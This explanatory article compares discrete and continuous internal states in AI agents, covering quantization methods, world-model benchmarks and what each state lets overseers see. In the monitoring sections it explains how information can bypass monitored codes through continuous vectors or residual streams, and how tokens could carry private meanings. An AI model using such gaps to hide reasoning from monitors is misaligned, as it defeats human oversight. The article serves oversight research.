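# Discrete and continuous internal states in AI agents: what each costs and what each lets overseers see

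## What is an agent's internal state, and when is it discrete?

An AI agent is a program that works at a task over many steps. At each step it takes in information, chooses an action, carries it out and looks at the result. To do this it needs an internal state, which is information it computes and carries forward to later steps, such as a goal, a half-finished plan or the last known position of an object. Designers can hold this state as symbols from a finite set, such as words or numbered codes, or as long lists of real numbers. The choice affects how capable the agent is. It also affects how much people can learn about the agent while it runs, which is why safety researchers and AI companies disagree about which kind to build.

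Many current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that learned to predict text. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) call such models "stateless" because nothing persists in them from one call to the next. The program around the model provides the persistence by running a loop. For example, an agent repairing a failing software test reads the error log and adds it to its working memory, along with any old notes that seem relevant. It reasons by having the model write some lines about the likely cause. It then acts by editing a file, and stores a note for next time, perhaps that the full test suite takes an hour. When a new log arrives, the loop starts over.

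### Tokens, embeddings and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 entries or more. Because the network does arithmetic, it first uses a table to replace each token with its embedding, a vector (list) of perhaps a few thousand numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then processes the embedding, and each layer computes a new vector from the previous layer's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. These intermediate vectors are called activations, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

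After the top layer, the model has to turn the vector back into a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of reasoning about chess, says the model first computes its final vector, the hidden state, and then reduces it to a single token. Suppose the hidden state gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Lyon" 30%. If the model picks "Paris", the token doesn't show that "Lyon" came second or how probable each word was. According to the paper, whatever the hidden state represented beyond the chosen word "is discarded at the moment of decoding".

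### Where an agent carries its state

Some activations outlive the forward pass. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, every layer saves a key vector and a value vector for each token, and the model uses them when it processes later tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) treats this key-value cache as the transformer's hidden state in the wider sense. The cache grows with the length of the text, whereas a recurrent network, an older design, compresses the whole past into one vector of fixed size. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, information in the cache can only move upward through the layers. What layer 20 computes for one token can feed layer 21 for the next token, but never layer 5. This matters a good deal for oversight, because a chain of reasoning that needs more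 steps than the model has layers must at some point be output as a token and fed back in at the bottom layer.

Agents that play games or steer robots often carry their state in a world model, a learned model that predicts how the surroundings respond to the agent's actions. A single frame of the video game Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the agent has to infer the direction from earlier frames. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, represents the state in general as a latent state s_t, which an encoder infers from the observations and actions up to time t. The model then predicts the next state, the next observation and the reward from s_t and the chosen action. The survey lists both continuous vectors and discrete tokens among the forms that world models use.

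The third carrier is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes to itself while working on a task. Korbak and colleagues describe it as working memory because the model rereads each line it has written. Some newer designs instead use latent reasoning, which feeds the hidden state straight back in as the next input without turning it into words.

Long-term memory outlasts the task. Sumers and colleagues give the example of Reflexion, an agent that reflects on its failed attempts and stores its conclusions as sentences, such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". They call text the *de facto* internal representation of language agents. A text memory can still rely on vectors, though. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores its skills as program code but retrieves them by comparing embeddings, so an overseer can read a stored skill but can less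 easily tell why the agent recalled it.

Finally, agents send messages to other agents, and these messages hold part of the state of a team of agents considered as one system. The messages are mostly text now, but they don't have to be. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in vectors, whether shared memories consist of vectors, and whether one agent receives parts of another's key-value cache.

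### Why finite precision does not settle the matter

A discrete state is drawn from a finite set of distinct symbols or codes. A continuous state is a vector of real numbers, which the computer stores at finite precision. One could object that every state in a computer is therefore discrete, because a vector of 16-bit numbers, for example, can take only finitely many values.

The objection is mathematically correct. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) states as a proposition that a recurrent network whose state consists of D numbers of k bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between listed states by fixed rules. For 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, the automaton has 2^65,536 states, a number with nearly 20,000 decimal digits. Nobody can list that many states, and a running agent will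 almost never be in the same one twice.

A state can be discrete even if it has too many possible combinations to list. For example, 32 symbols with 32 possible values each have 2^160 combinations. Such a state is discrete because each symbol has only a few possible values, every value recurs often, and the rest of the network receives only those values. Replacing one value with another is a definite change, whereas changing the last bit of one number in a vector usually has no effect. A vector's bit patterns also depend on how the numbers happen to be stored. Engineers often convert a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which replaces every bit pattern, and its behaviour barely changes.

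One can try to impose symbols afterwards by dividing the space of vectors into cells and treating each cell as a state. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes this as the oldest way of recovering a finite machine from a recurrent network. It reports that coarse cells group together histories that the network treats differently, but the number of cells in a finer division grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and no known method picks the right resolution in advance. Dividing the range of each of 4,096 numbers in two gives 2^4,096 cells.

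### Counting the bits

Bandwidth is the number of bits a state can carry from one step to the next. A choice among N symbols carries at most log₂ N bits, so a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. Several symbols carry at most the sum of their individual limits, and a vector carries at most the number of entries times the bits per entry.

| State | Calculation | Ceiling in bits |
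|---|---|---|
| One code from a list of 512 | log₂ 512 | 9 |
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | log₂ 100,000 | 16.6 |
| 32 categorical variables with 32 values each | 32 × 5 | 160 |
| A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |

The vector's maximum capacity in bits is almost 4,000 times the token's. Zhu and colleagues similarly count about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, which they describe as a 2,700-fold gap in bandwidth.

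These figures are upper limits, and a state may hold less information than they allow. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compresses the output of an agent's tools into vectors, gives a formula that counts only a vector's effective coordinates and, for each one, only the values the model can tell apart. If 500 of the 4,096 numbers vary independently and the model can distinguish four levels of each, the vector carries 1,000 bits.

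Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a vector can hold in practice. They froze a language model, placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned that vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. They measured the information in the vector as the drop in the model's uncertainty about the text. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers and a ceiling of 32,768 bits, the drop was about 2,120 bits on passages from books, or 6.5% of the ceiling. The larger Llama-3.1-8B reached about 4,900 bits. These amounts are far below the ceiling, but they still put hundreds of tokens' worth of information in one vector. However, each vector came from a separate search for its text. Kuratov and colleagues note that trained encoders, which produce a vector without such a search, typically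 fit no more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss.

Text also carries less information than it could. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) puts the limit for an agent's written memory at about 17 bits per token. At that rate, the paper's theoretical minimum for its benchmark, 110 to 281 bits, would fit in 7 to 17 tokens. But the most compact natural-language version that the model could decode reliably took about 20 tokens for each component of the state, and a terser code of about 10.5 tokens per component led to more decoding errors. More bits don't always make a better state, either. IRIS, an agent with a discrete world model, encodes each frame of a game in 160 bits, and its successor Δ-IRIS uses 40. In *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), Δ-IRIS reconstructed the hardest frames with minor errors, while IRIS failed. Δ-IRIS has less to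 encode in each frame because its encoder takes the preceding frames into account.

### Discrete, low-bandwidth and legible

People who favour discrete states often have a third property in mind, legibility. A state is legible if a human or an automated reader can understand it without special decoding. A short English sentence is discrete, low-bandwidth and legible, which may be why these properties are easy to confuse, but none of them guarantees the others.

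Discrete codes that an agent learns for itself can be hard to interpret. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined a version of the IRIS agent that uses vector quantization, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, here of 512 codes. Each code is discrete and carries at most nine bits. The researchers compared the codes with the parts of the game image they went with, and found that only a handful matched something recognisable, such as water or grass, while most had no consistent meaning.

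A long text is discrete but can still carry a lot of information. A reasoning trace of 4,000 tokens can hold up to about 66,000 bits, slightly more than the 4,096-number vector can. How words compare with vectors therefore depends heavily on what counts as a step. Between one token and the next, words carry far less information than vectors can. But an agent that writes pages of notes can pass a lot of information from one round of the agent loop to the next, including things a reader might miss. A continuous state, such as a single temperature reading in degrees, can be perfectly legible.

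In a middle case, people cannot read the state directly but can extract its contents with a simple tool. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression that reads a property from a network's activations. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on two world models, IRIS, which uses discrete tokens, and DIAMOND, which is continuous, for the games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores from both models. Probes find only the properties someone thought to train them for, so they give weaker access than reading the state directly, but in these two games probing did not depend on a discrete design.

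### What overseers need from a state

Three oversight tasks recur in arguments about discrete states, and they make different demands.

Monitoring means watching an agent at work to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions or hidden plans. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that another language model now commonly does this job, reviewing the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. Such a monitor needs a state that is legible and contains the reasoning that matters. Discreteness alone contributes little to this. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could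 in principle use ordinary tokens with private meanings, but they expect current models to stay readable because training on human text gives them a strong habit of using words as people do. Overseers can also monitor vectors to some extent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer.

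Verification is the attempt to prove that a system obeys a stated rule in every situation the rule covers, including those that nobody tested. The standard technique, model checking, explores every state a system can reach and looks for a violation. It needs a finite set of states small enough to search, exactly defined transitions between them, and variables that can express the rule. For example, the rule "never open the valve while the pump is running" requires a variable for the valve and one for the pump. If the real system is too large, engineers check a finite abstraction, which is a small state machine that stands in for it. But even a finite system can be intractable to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that, for fixed-precision transformers that read ordinary discrete symbols, deciding whether a transformer accepts any input at all can take time that grows doubly exponentially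 with its size, under standard assumptions. Their result concerns the worst case and a simplified form of attention, so particular networks may be easier.

Anomaly detection compares an agent's states with a record of normal operation and raises an alarm when they differ from it. It needs states that represent normal operation in a compact, repeatable way, but they don't have to be interpretable. The private code of 512 symbols might therefore work well, even though people can't read it. There are only 262,144 possible pairs of successive codes, so a program can count how often each pair occurs and flag any that are new. A vector almost never repeats exactly, so a detector for continuous states has to measure distances instead, and someone has to choose the distance that triggers an alarm. With the discrete code, an unusual situation will look normal if the nearest entry in the list is a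 common one.

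## How is a neural network made to hold a discrete state?

The layers of a neural network compute with real numbers, so a designer who wants a discrete state has to add a step that replaces a vector with one of a fixed set of values. This step is easy to perform but harder to train through, because networks learn by small adjustments and a choice between symbols can't change by a small amount.

### Vector quantization, step by step

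*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the best-known method, the VQ-VAE. A VQ-VAE is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an input and rebuild it. The encoder turns the input into a vector, a quantizer replaces that vector with the nearest entry in the codebook, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that entry alone.

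Suppose each vector has two numbers and the codebook holds (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). If the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.3), its squared distances from the four codes are 0.73, 0.13, 1.13 and 0.53, so the quantizer picks the nearest code, (1,0). Identifying one of four codes takes two bits, and the decoder receives only that information. An output of (0.9, 0.1) would also become (1,0), so the decoder can't tell the two outputs apart.

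Real models do this at many positions at once. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed colour images of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32-by-32 grid, with one of 512 codes at each position. Each compressed image took 9,216 bits, about 43 times fewer than the original, and the rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier.

Training needs a gradient, which measures how the error would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Quantization prevents a useful gradient from reaching the encoder. If the encoder's output moves from 0.8 to 0.81, the decoder still receives (1,0) and the error stays the same, so the gradient is zero and the encoder learns nothing. At the boundary between two codes, the decoder's input jumps and the gradient is undefined.

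The usual solution to this problem is the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input, unchanged, to the encoder's output. If the decoder would make a smaller error with a second number larger than 0, the copied gradient pushes the encoder's second number up from 0.3. The decoder's input stays at (1,0) until that number passes 0.5, when the nearest code becomes (1,1).

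The copied gradient is an approximation because it is computed at (1, 0) but applied at (0.8, 0.3). *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting estimates as biased but effective. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* that if the loss is smooth, the squared error in the gradient is at most proportional to the squared distance between the output and its code. A codebook that fits the outputs closely therefore loses less information and makes training more accurate.

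The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, has three terms:

L = reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here z is the encoder's output, e is the chosen code, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The reconstruction error trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. The copied gradient skips the codebook, so a separate codebook term, ‖sg[z] − e‖², trains it by moving the chosen code towards the encoder's output. In the example, one update with a step size of 0.1 would move the code from (1,0) to (0.96, 0.06).

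The commitment term, weighted by β, moves the encoder's output towards the code. Without it, the outputs could keep growing faster than the codes could follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that results hardly varied for values of β between 0.1 and 2.

### Codebook collapse

Each update moves only the codes that the quantizer has just chosen. Suppose that, early in training, the encoder's outputs drift until their first number is always above 0.5. No output is then closest to (0,0) or (0,1), so those two codes stop moving, and the nominally two-bit state carries only one bit. This is called codebook collapse, and it can leave most of the entries in a large codebook unused.

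Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, attribute the problem to this drift, and *NSVQ* (2026) gives much the same explanation. The starting position also matters. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) points out that the nearest-code rule doesn't guarantee that every code will be assigned an input, and recommends training the codebook to match the distribution of the encoder's outputs.

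One remedy is to move the dead codes. SoundStream, an audio compressor, replaces rarely used codes with encoder outputs picked at random from the current training batch. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reset them to an average of recent encoder outputs, which improved reconstruction. Shortening each code from 64 numbers to 16, while adding codes to keep the codebook's total size constant, improved it further.

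Other methods stop codes from dying by moving the whole codebook together. SimVQ passes all the codes through one learned linear map, so an update prompted by one code also shifts the others. Lu and colleagues propose replacing the linear map with a small transformer, or using a simpler rule that moves unchosen codes along with the chosen one, and moves the nearest codes most. Larger batches also help, because more codes get chosen before the encoder changes.

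The share of codes in use can be a misleading measure of a codebook's quality. In one test in *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023), an image generator used 81% of its 1,024 codes, but those 829 codes can still carry 9.7 of a possible 10 bits. Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the quantizer with the lowest possible error uses every code, but that using every code doesn't guarantee a low error. For example, assigning codes at random would use the whole codebook but preserve no information about the input.

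### Categories, grids and stacks

The Dreamer agents, which learn a world model and practise inside it, get their discrete values by random sampling rather than by looking for a nearest code. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes DreamerV2, whose state has 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each. For each variable, the encoder gives every class a probability, and the program draws one class using those probabilities. The result is a list of 1,024 zeros and ones with exactly 32 ones. DreamerV2 also uses the straight-through trick, so the decoder receives the drawn classes and the gradient flows back through the probabilities.

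Categories may help an agent represent uncertain futures. The first Dreamer described each number in its state with a bell curve, which has a single peak. If a door in a game might lead to either of two rooms, a bell curve has to be centred somewhere between them to cover both, whereas a categorical variable can give each room a probability of one half. Hafner and colleagues offer this as one of several hypotheses and say they don't know why categories improved their agent.

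Because the codes are drawn at random, the same frame can also produce different codes on different occasions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable in DreamerV3 so that no class has zero probability. They did this because the training loss had occasionally spiked. In a state with 32 such variables, at least one draw would come from the uniform part in about 27% of steps. Anyone who compares codes across runs has to allow for this noise.

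Finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which Mentzer and colleagues introduced, uses no learned codebook. The encoder outputs a few numbers, typically fewer than ten, and FSQ squashes each into a fixed range and rounds it to a whole number. Three numbers with three levels each (−1, 0 and 1) give 27 possible codes. FSQ would squash the output (0.8, 0.3) from the earlier example to about (0.66, 0.29) and round it to (1, 0).

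FSQ's grid is fixed, so it needs neither the codebook term nor the commitment term, and no code can be left behind when the encoder's outputs drift. The image generator that used 81% of its learned codes used 100% of the grid with FSQ, and the pictures were about equally good.

A grid leaves codes unused when the data don't fit its shape. Suppose the encoder's outputs are spread evenly along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1). A learned codebook can place four codes along that line. A grid with two levels per number also has four codes, but two of them lie off the diagonal and go unused, so its average squared error is four times the codebook's. Mentzer and colleagues expect the encoder to make up for this by learning to spread its outputs over the grid.

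Fang and colleagues doubt that finite scalar quantization (FSQ) is better than vector quantization. Any FSQ grid is also a possible codebook for vector quantization, so the best codebook can never do worse than the best grid with the same number of codes. When they gave each method the same features and the same number of bits, recent versions of vector quantization had the lowest error. They attribute vector quantization's poor results in earlier comparisons to codebook collapse. If they are right, FSQ's main advantage is that it is easy to train, and that advantage shrinks as remedies for collapse improve.

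Grids can preserve the order of values, which Dreamer's categories lose. Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) note in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* that any two classes of a categorical variable are equally far apart when the network receives them as one-hot vectors (a single one and the rest zeros). If the classes stand for a joint bent by 10, 20 or 90 degrees, the network has to learn that the first two are similar. On a grid, similar values can sit next to each other.

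Residual quantization reduces the error by using several codes in sequence. After (0.8, 0.3) becomes (1, 0), the remainder is (−0.2, 0.3). If a second codebook contains the four vectors (±0.25, ±0.25), the quantizer picks (−0.25, 0.25), and the two codes add up to (0.75, 0.25). The second code takes two more bits and reduces the squared error from 0.13 to 0.005. *Autoregressive Image Generation using Residual Quantization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses such stacks to represent a 256-by-256 image on a grid of only 8 by 8 positions. But the later codes are hard to interpret separately because they correct the earlier ones.

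### Adding codebooks to a language model

All of these methods were designed to compress inputs such as images. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) applied the idea inside existing language models. It replaces the activation vector at a chosen place in the network with the sum of the k codes most similar to it, where k might be 1, 8 or 100 and the codebook has thousands of entries. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their length. For an activation of (0.8, 0.3), the code (1, 0) scores 0.94 and (1, 1) scores 0.91, so with k = 1 the network would continue with (1, 0). An activation of (8, 3) would get the same code, so the activation's original length is lost.

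Tamkin and colleagues then continue training the whole model on next-token prediction, with a second loss that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Without this loss, the code vectors can grow and make training unstable. When they trained only the codebooks and froze the rest of the model, performance was much worse. An overseer therefore can't just attach codebooks to a finished model and read them, because the developer has to retrain the model and deploy the new version.

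The new version is somewhat weaker. With eight codes for each attention head (a part of the network that brings in information from other tokens), a model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token of Wikipedia text correctly 46.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the original. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters scored about as well as the version with eight codes. Using 64 codes per head recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy.

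### The continuous bypass

Most agents that researchers describe as discrete are hybrids that keep a continuous vector alongside the discrete codes. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as representative of agents with latent world models. DreamerV3's state consists of a set of categorical variables, z, and a recurrent vector, h. At every step, the network updates h from the previous h, the previous z and the last action. The encoder then computes the new z from h and the current frame, and the network that chooses actions takes both as input.

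The recurrent vector can hold much more information than the categories. In DreamerV2 it has 600 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold 9,600 bits, compared with 160 for the categories. The gap widens with scale. From the smallest version of DreamerV3 to the largest, the vector grows from 1,024 numbers to 12,288, while the number of categorical variables stays fixed and each goes from 16 classes to 96, which adds less than three bits per variable. Their successor, Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), compresses its video frames into continuous representations instead.

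Suppose an agent picks up a key and reaches a locked door 200 frames later. The current frame shows the door but not the key. The decoder receives both h and z, so training doesn't force the codes to repeat what h holds, and the key may be recorded only in h. The agent's codes at the door could be the same with or without the key, even though it acts differently. A monitor that reads only the current codes would miss the reason for the action. A finite abstraction built from those codes would merge the two situations into one state and mispredict what happens next.

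The network computes h by a fixed rule from earlier codes and actions, though, so the bypass brings in no outside information. Someone with the network and a complete log of the episode could recompute h, but the result would be another long vector that still needs interpreting.

In a transformer, information can also bypass the discrete codes through the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output and which later layers take as input. Tamkin and colleagues place their codebooks just before this addition and leave the stream continuous, because deep networks are hard to train without it. The codes at layer 10 therefore show only what the quantized parts of layer 10 added to the stream, not what layers 1 to 9 had already added.

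How much information bypasses the codes depends on where the codebooks are. If every attention head has one, all information from earlier tokens passes through a code, and the current token and the codes from every layer together determine the residual stream. If only some layers have codebooks, or only the feedforward blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time), attention can carry continuous vectors from token to token without converting them to codes.

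A small experiment by Tamkin and colleagues suggests how much a network can rely on its unquantized parts. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from a 100-state machine and checked how often it produced a valid next state. The ordinary model did so 96.8% of the time. With one code per attention head and continuous feedforward blocks, the figure was 96.4%. Also limiting the feedforward blocks to one code each lowered it to 63.7%, and it took 128 codes at each place to bring it back to 95.8%.

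In the version with one code everywhere, replacing the feedforward codes with those of another state made the model predict as if it were in that state, while replacing the attention codes had a much smaller effect. Someone who monitored only the attention codes would therefore have missed most of the information about the machine's state.

Some agents act on codes alone. In the world model that Scannell and colleagues built with FSQ, the parts that predict the next state, estimate rewards and choose actions all take the code as their state. They tested it on robot-control tasks in which the agent directly observes quantities describing the robot's situation, so it has little need to remember earlier steps. *Smaller World Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Robine, Uelwer and Harmeling, 2020) describes an agent trained to play Atari games that chooses its actions from a 6-by-6 grid of codes,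 with 128 possible codes at each position, or 252 bits in all. The world model also has a continuous memory, but the agent needs it only for training. During play, the agent can't remember anything older than the last four frames, because the codes cover only those.

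## Do world models work better with discrete or continuous states?

The main evidence for discrete world models is an experiment with Atari games. In 2020 Hafner and colleagues trained their DreamerV2 agent on 55 games, then trained a version that replaced its categorical variables with Gaussian ones (numbers drawn from bell curves). The categorical version scored higher on 42 games and lower on 8. The researchers counted the other 5 as ties because the scores were within 5% of each other.

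The size of the gain depends on how one averages scores across games. The researchers' preferred measure divides each score by the human world record, caps the result at 1 and takes the mean. On this measure, the categorical version got 0.25 and the Gaussian version 0.19. Relative to a professional player's scores, the averages were 11.33 and 3.71, but a few games that the player was bad at dominate those figures. Removing layer normalization, a routine rescaling of activations, nearly halved the 11.33 average but left the preferred measure at 0.25.

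Discrete states were also only one of the changes that made DreamerV2 work. Another was a loss that moves the model's predictions towards the encoder's states faster than it moves the states towards the predictions. Removing that loss lowered the preferred measure to 0.16, a bigger drop than removing the discrete states caused.

Hafner and colleagues suggested three other possible advantages of categories, besides their ability to represent several possible futures. Sparse states (mostly zeros) might generalise better, categories might be easier to train, and they might suit abrupt events, such as entering a new room or picking up an item that then vanishes from the screen.

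Their next agent, DreamerV3, also used categorical states. Hafner and colleagues report that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data, and that every agent they trained in the game found diamonds within 100 million steps. IRIS and several other agents also used discrete codes. Continuous models have since matched or outperformed these agents on several benchmarks, but few of the comparisons change only the type of state.

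### A controlled test in small grid worlds

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find out why discrete codes help. They used Minigrid, a set of simple games in which an agent sees a picture of a grid and has to reach a green square. One grid was empty (64 possible situations), one had a wall with a gap in it (172), and one had a key and a locked door (292). In the two harder grids, each action had a 10% chance of turning into a different, random one.

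The researchers recorded a million steps of random wandering and trained three kinds of autoencoder on the pictures. The first produced ordinary dense vectors, and the second produced sparse vectors, whose few active entries could still take intermediate values. The third was a VQ-VAE, whose codes they wrote as one-hot vectors. They then froze each autoencoder and trained a small network to predict the next state from the current state and the action.

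The researchers measured accuracy by running each model forward for 30 steps, 10,000 times, and comparing how often it placed the agent in each situation with how often the real game did. On the empty grid, dense vectors and codes both gave nearly perfect models. On the grid with the wall, the models built on vectors rarely predicted that the agent would get through the gap. On the grid with the door, they were also poor at predicting that the agent would pick up the key and that it would pass through the door. An agent moving at random seldom does these things, so the training data contained few examples. The model built on codes predicted these rare events more accurately.

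This advantage disappeared once the prediction network was large enough, and every kind of state then gave an equally accurate model. As the researchers shrank the network, the models built on vectors got worse faster than the others. On the grid with the wall, lengthening the vector from 256 numbers to 9,216, the length of the one-hot state, didn't help.

Meyer and colleagues then asked whether the codes helped because of the information they held or because of how they represented it. They gave the codes from a single VQ-VAE to one model as one-hot vectors and to another as the learned codebook vectors. Both forms are discrete and carry the same information, but the model given one-hot vectors was far more accurate. They concluded that the benefit probably comes from the codes being sparse and binary rather than from their being discrete. They didn't test the effects of sparsity and binary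 form separately.

The researchers also trained agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At first the agent with codes learned more slowly than those with vectors, because its autoencoder took longer to train. When they trained the autoencoders beforehand, the agents with codes or sparse vectors needed a third to half as many updates as the agent with dense vectors.

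Finally, they tested how quickly the agents adapted to change by rearranging the grid with the wall every 40,000 steps and the grid with the door every 100,000. This is the average reward that each agent collected per layout:

| Agent's state | Wall with a gap | Key and door |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from rewards alone, with no autoencoder | 28 | 14 |
| Dense vectors | 382 | 866 |
| Sparse vectors | 574 | 1,033 |
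| One-hot codes | 674 | 1,324 |

Sparse vectors closed about two thirds of the gap between dense vectors and codes on one grid, and a little over a third on the other. Much of the benefit therefore didn't require discrete states. But more sparsity wasn't always better. In a separate experiment, agents did best when one in eight entries was a 1.

Minigrid suits discrete codes unusually well because the agent is always on one particular square and either has the key or doesn't. Meyer and colleagues list testing beyond such inherently discrete worlds as future work.

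### Robot control

One might expect vectors to do better in robot control, because a joint can sit at any angle and a small change in angle usually changes the effect only slightly. Zidan and colleagues say that continuous states suit control tasks in which the points between two states are meaningful.

In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested an agent with a continuous state on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It outperformed DreamerV3, which tended to become numerically unstable when controlling a simulated dog. They also trained a single 317-million-parameter agent to do 80 of the tasks.

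TD-MPC2's vectors somewhat resemble categories because the encoder splits each vector into groups and rescales every group into positive numbers that add up to 1. A group might be (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), where a categorical variable would be (1, 0, 0). Hansen and colleagues chose this form because it encourages sparse states without forcing them, and they describe it as essential to stable training.

However, the comparison with DreamerV3 doesn't isolate the effect of using discrete or continuous states. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing its observations, whereas TD-MPC2 learns by predicting its own next state, the rewards and the long-run value of actions.

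Scannell and colleagues removed that difference with DC-MPC, an agent that learns without rebuilding observations and whose state consists only of finite scalar quantization codes. This discrete state is not especially small. In the standard version, it has 512 parts with 15 possible codes each, or about 2,000 bits, more than ten times what DreamerV2's categories hold.

To choose an action, DC-MPC tries out several hundred short action sequences in its world model, refines the best ones over six rounds and carries out the first action of a promising sequence. During training, the model samples one code at each predicted step, but during planning it averages the possible codes, weighted by probability, because random sampling would make the plans noisy. If a value is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the planner continues with 0.25, which isn't one of the allowed values. Logging the agent's codes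 would therefore give an overseer a discrete record of what the agent observed, but not of the states it predicted while planning.

Scannell and colleagues compared DC-MPC with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, TD-MPC2's predecessor and SAC, which has no world model. They used 30 tasks with simulated bodies, 45 with a robot arm and 5 with a muscle-driven hand. DC-MPC roughly matched TD-MPC2 overall and beat the others. Its clearest wins over TD-MPC2 came with the humanoid and the dog, which has 223 observed quantities and 38 controls. But its designers adjusted some settings for particular tasks, which TD-MPC2's designers had avoided. Scannell and colleagues also ran a fairer test, using DC-MPC's discrete state inside TD-MPC2. This improved results on ten tasks with simulated bodies and made little difference on ten with the robot arm.

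Scannell and colleagues also varied the parts of their design separately, on 20 tasks. They started with a continuous state trained with squared error, which penalises the distance between the predicted vector and the right one. Rounding that state to codes, while still training with squared error, made the agent learn faster. It learned faster still when the model was trained by classification, which gives every code a probability, and drew a random code at each predicted step. Classification without the random draws didn't bring this extra gain, so the researchers attribute the gain to the draws. Random draws didn't reliably help agents with continuous states. Versions that drew vectors from one bell curve, or from a mixture of three, sometimes learned faster with the simulated bodies but did far worse with the robot arm.

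When Scannell and colleagues gave their prediction network one-hot vectors, the agent failed to learn. This seems to conflict with Meyer and colleagues, who found one-hot vectors far better than codebook vectors. Scannell's agent probably failed because one-hot vectors lose the order of the codes, which matters for joint angles. Order would be less useful in a grid, where two neighbouring squares can be on opposite sides of a wall, and a VQ-VAE's codes have no built-in order anyway.

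### Visual detail and large video models

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffusion for World Modeling* that discrete codes can lose small visual details that matter to an agent. Their world model, DIAMOND, works directly with images. It turns random noise into the next frame in three passes through a network, guided by recent frames and actions.

They tested DIAMOND on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an agent about two hours of play per game. On its scale, random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. DIAMOND averaged 1.46, compared with 1.27 for STORM, 1.10 for DreamerV3 and 1.05 for IRIS, all of which use discrete codes. The raw scores on individual games vary much more:

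| Game | IRIS | DreamerV3 | STORM | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 932 | 1,028 | 3,699 |
| Breakout | 84 | 31 | 16 | 133 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 15,565 | 17,564 | 20,673 |
| Bank Heist | 53 | 649 | 641 | 20 |
| Battle Zone | 13,074 | 12,250 | 13,540 | 4,702 |
| Frostbite | 259 | 909 | 1,316 | 274 |

DIAMOND scored higher than IRIS on 18 of the 26 games and higher than DreamerV3 on 15, but higher than STORM on only 12. Without the best and worst quarters of the results, DIAMOND and STORM both average 0.64.

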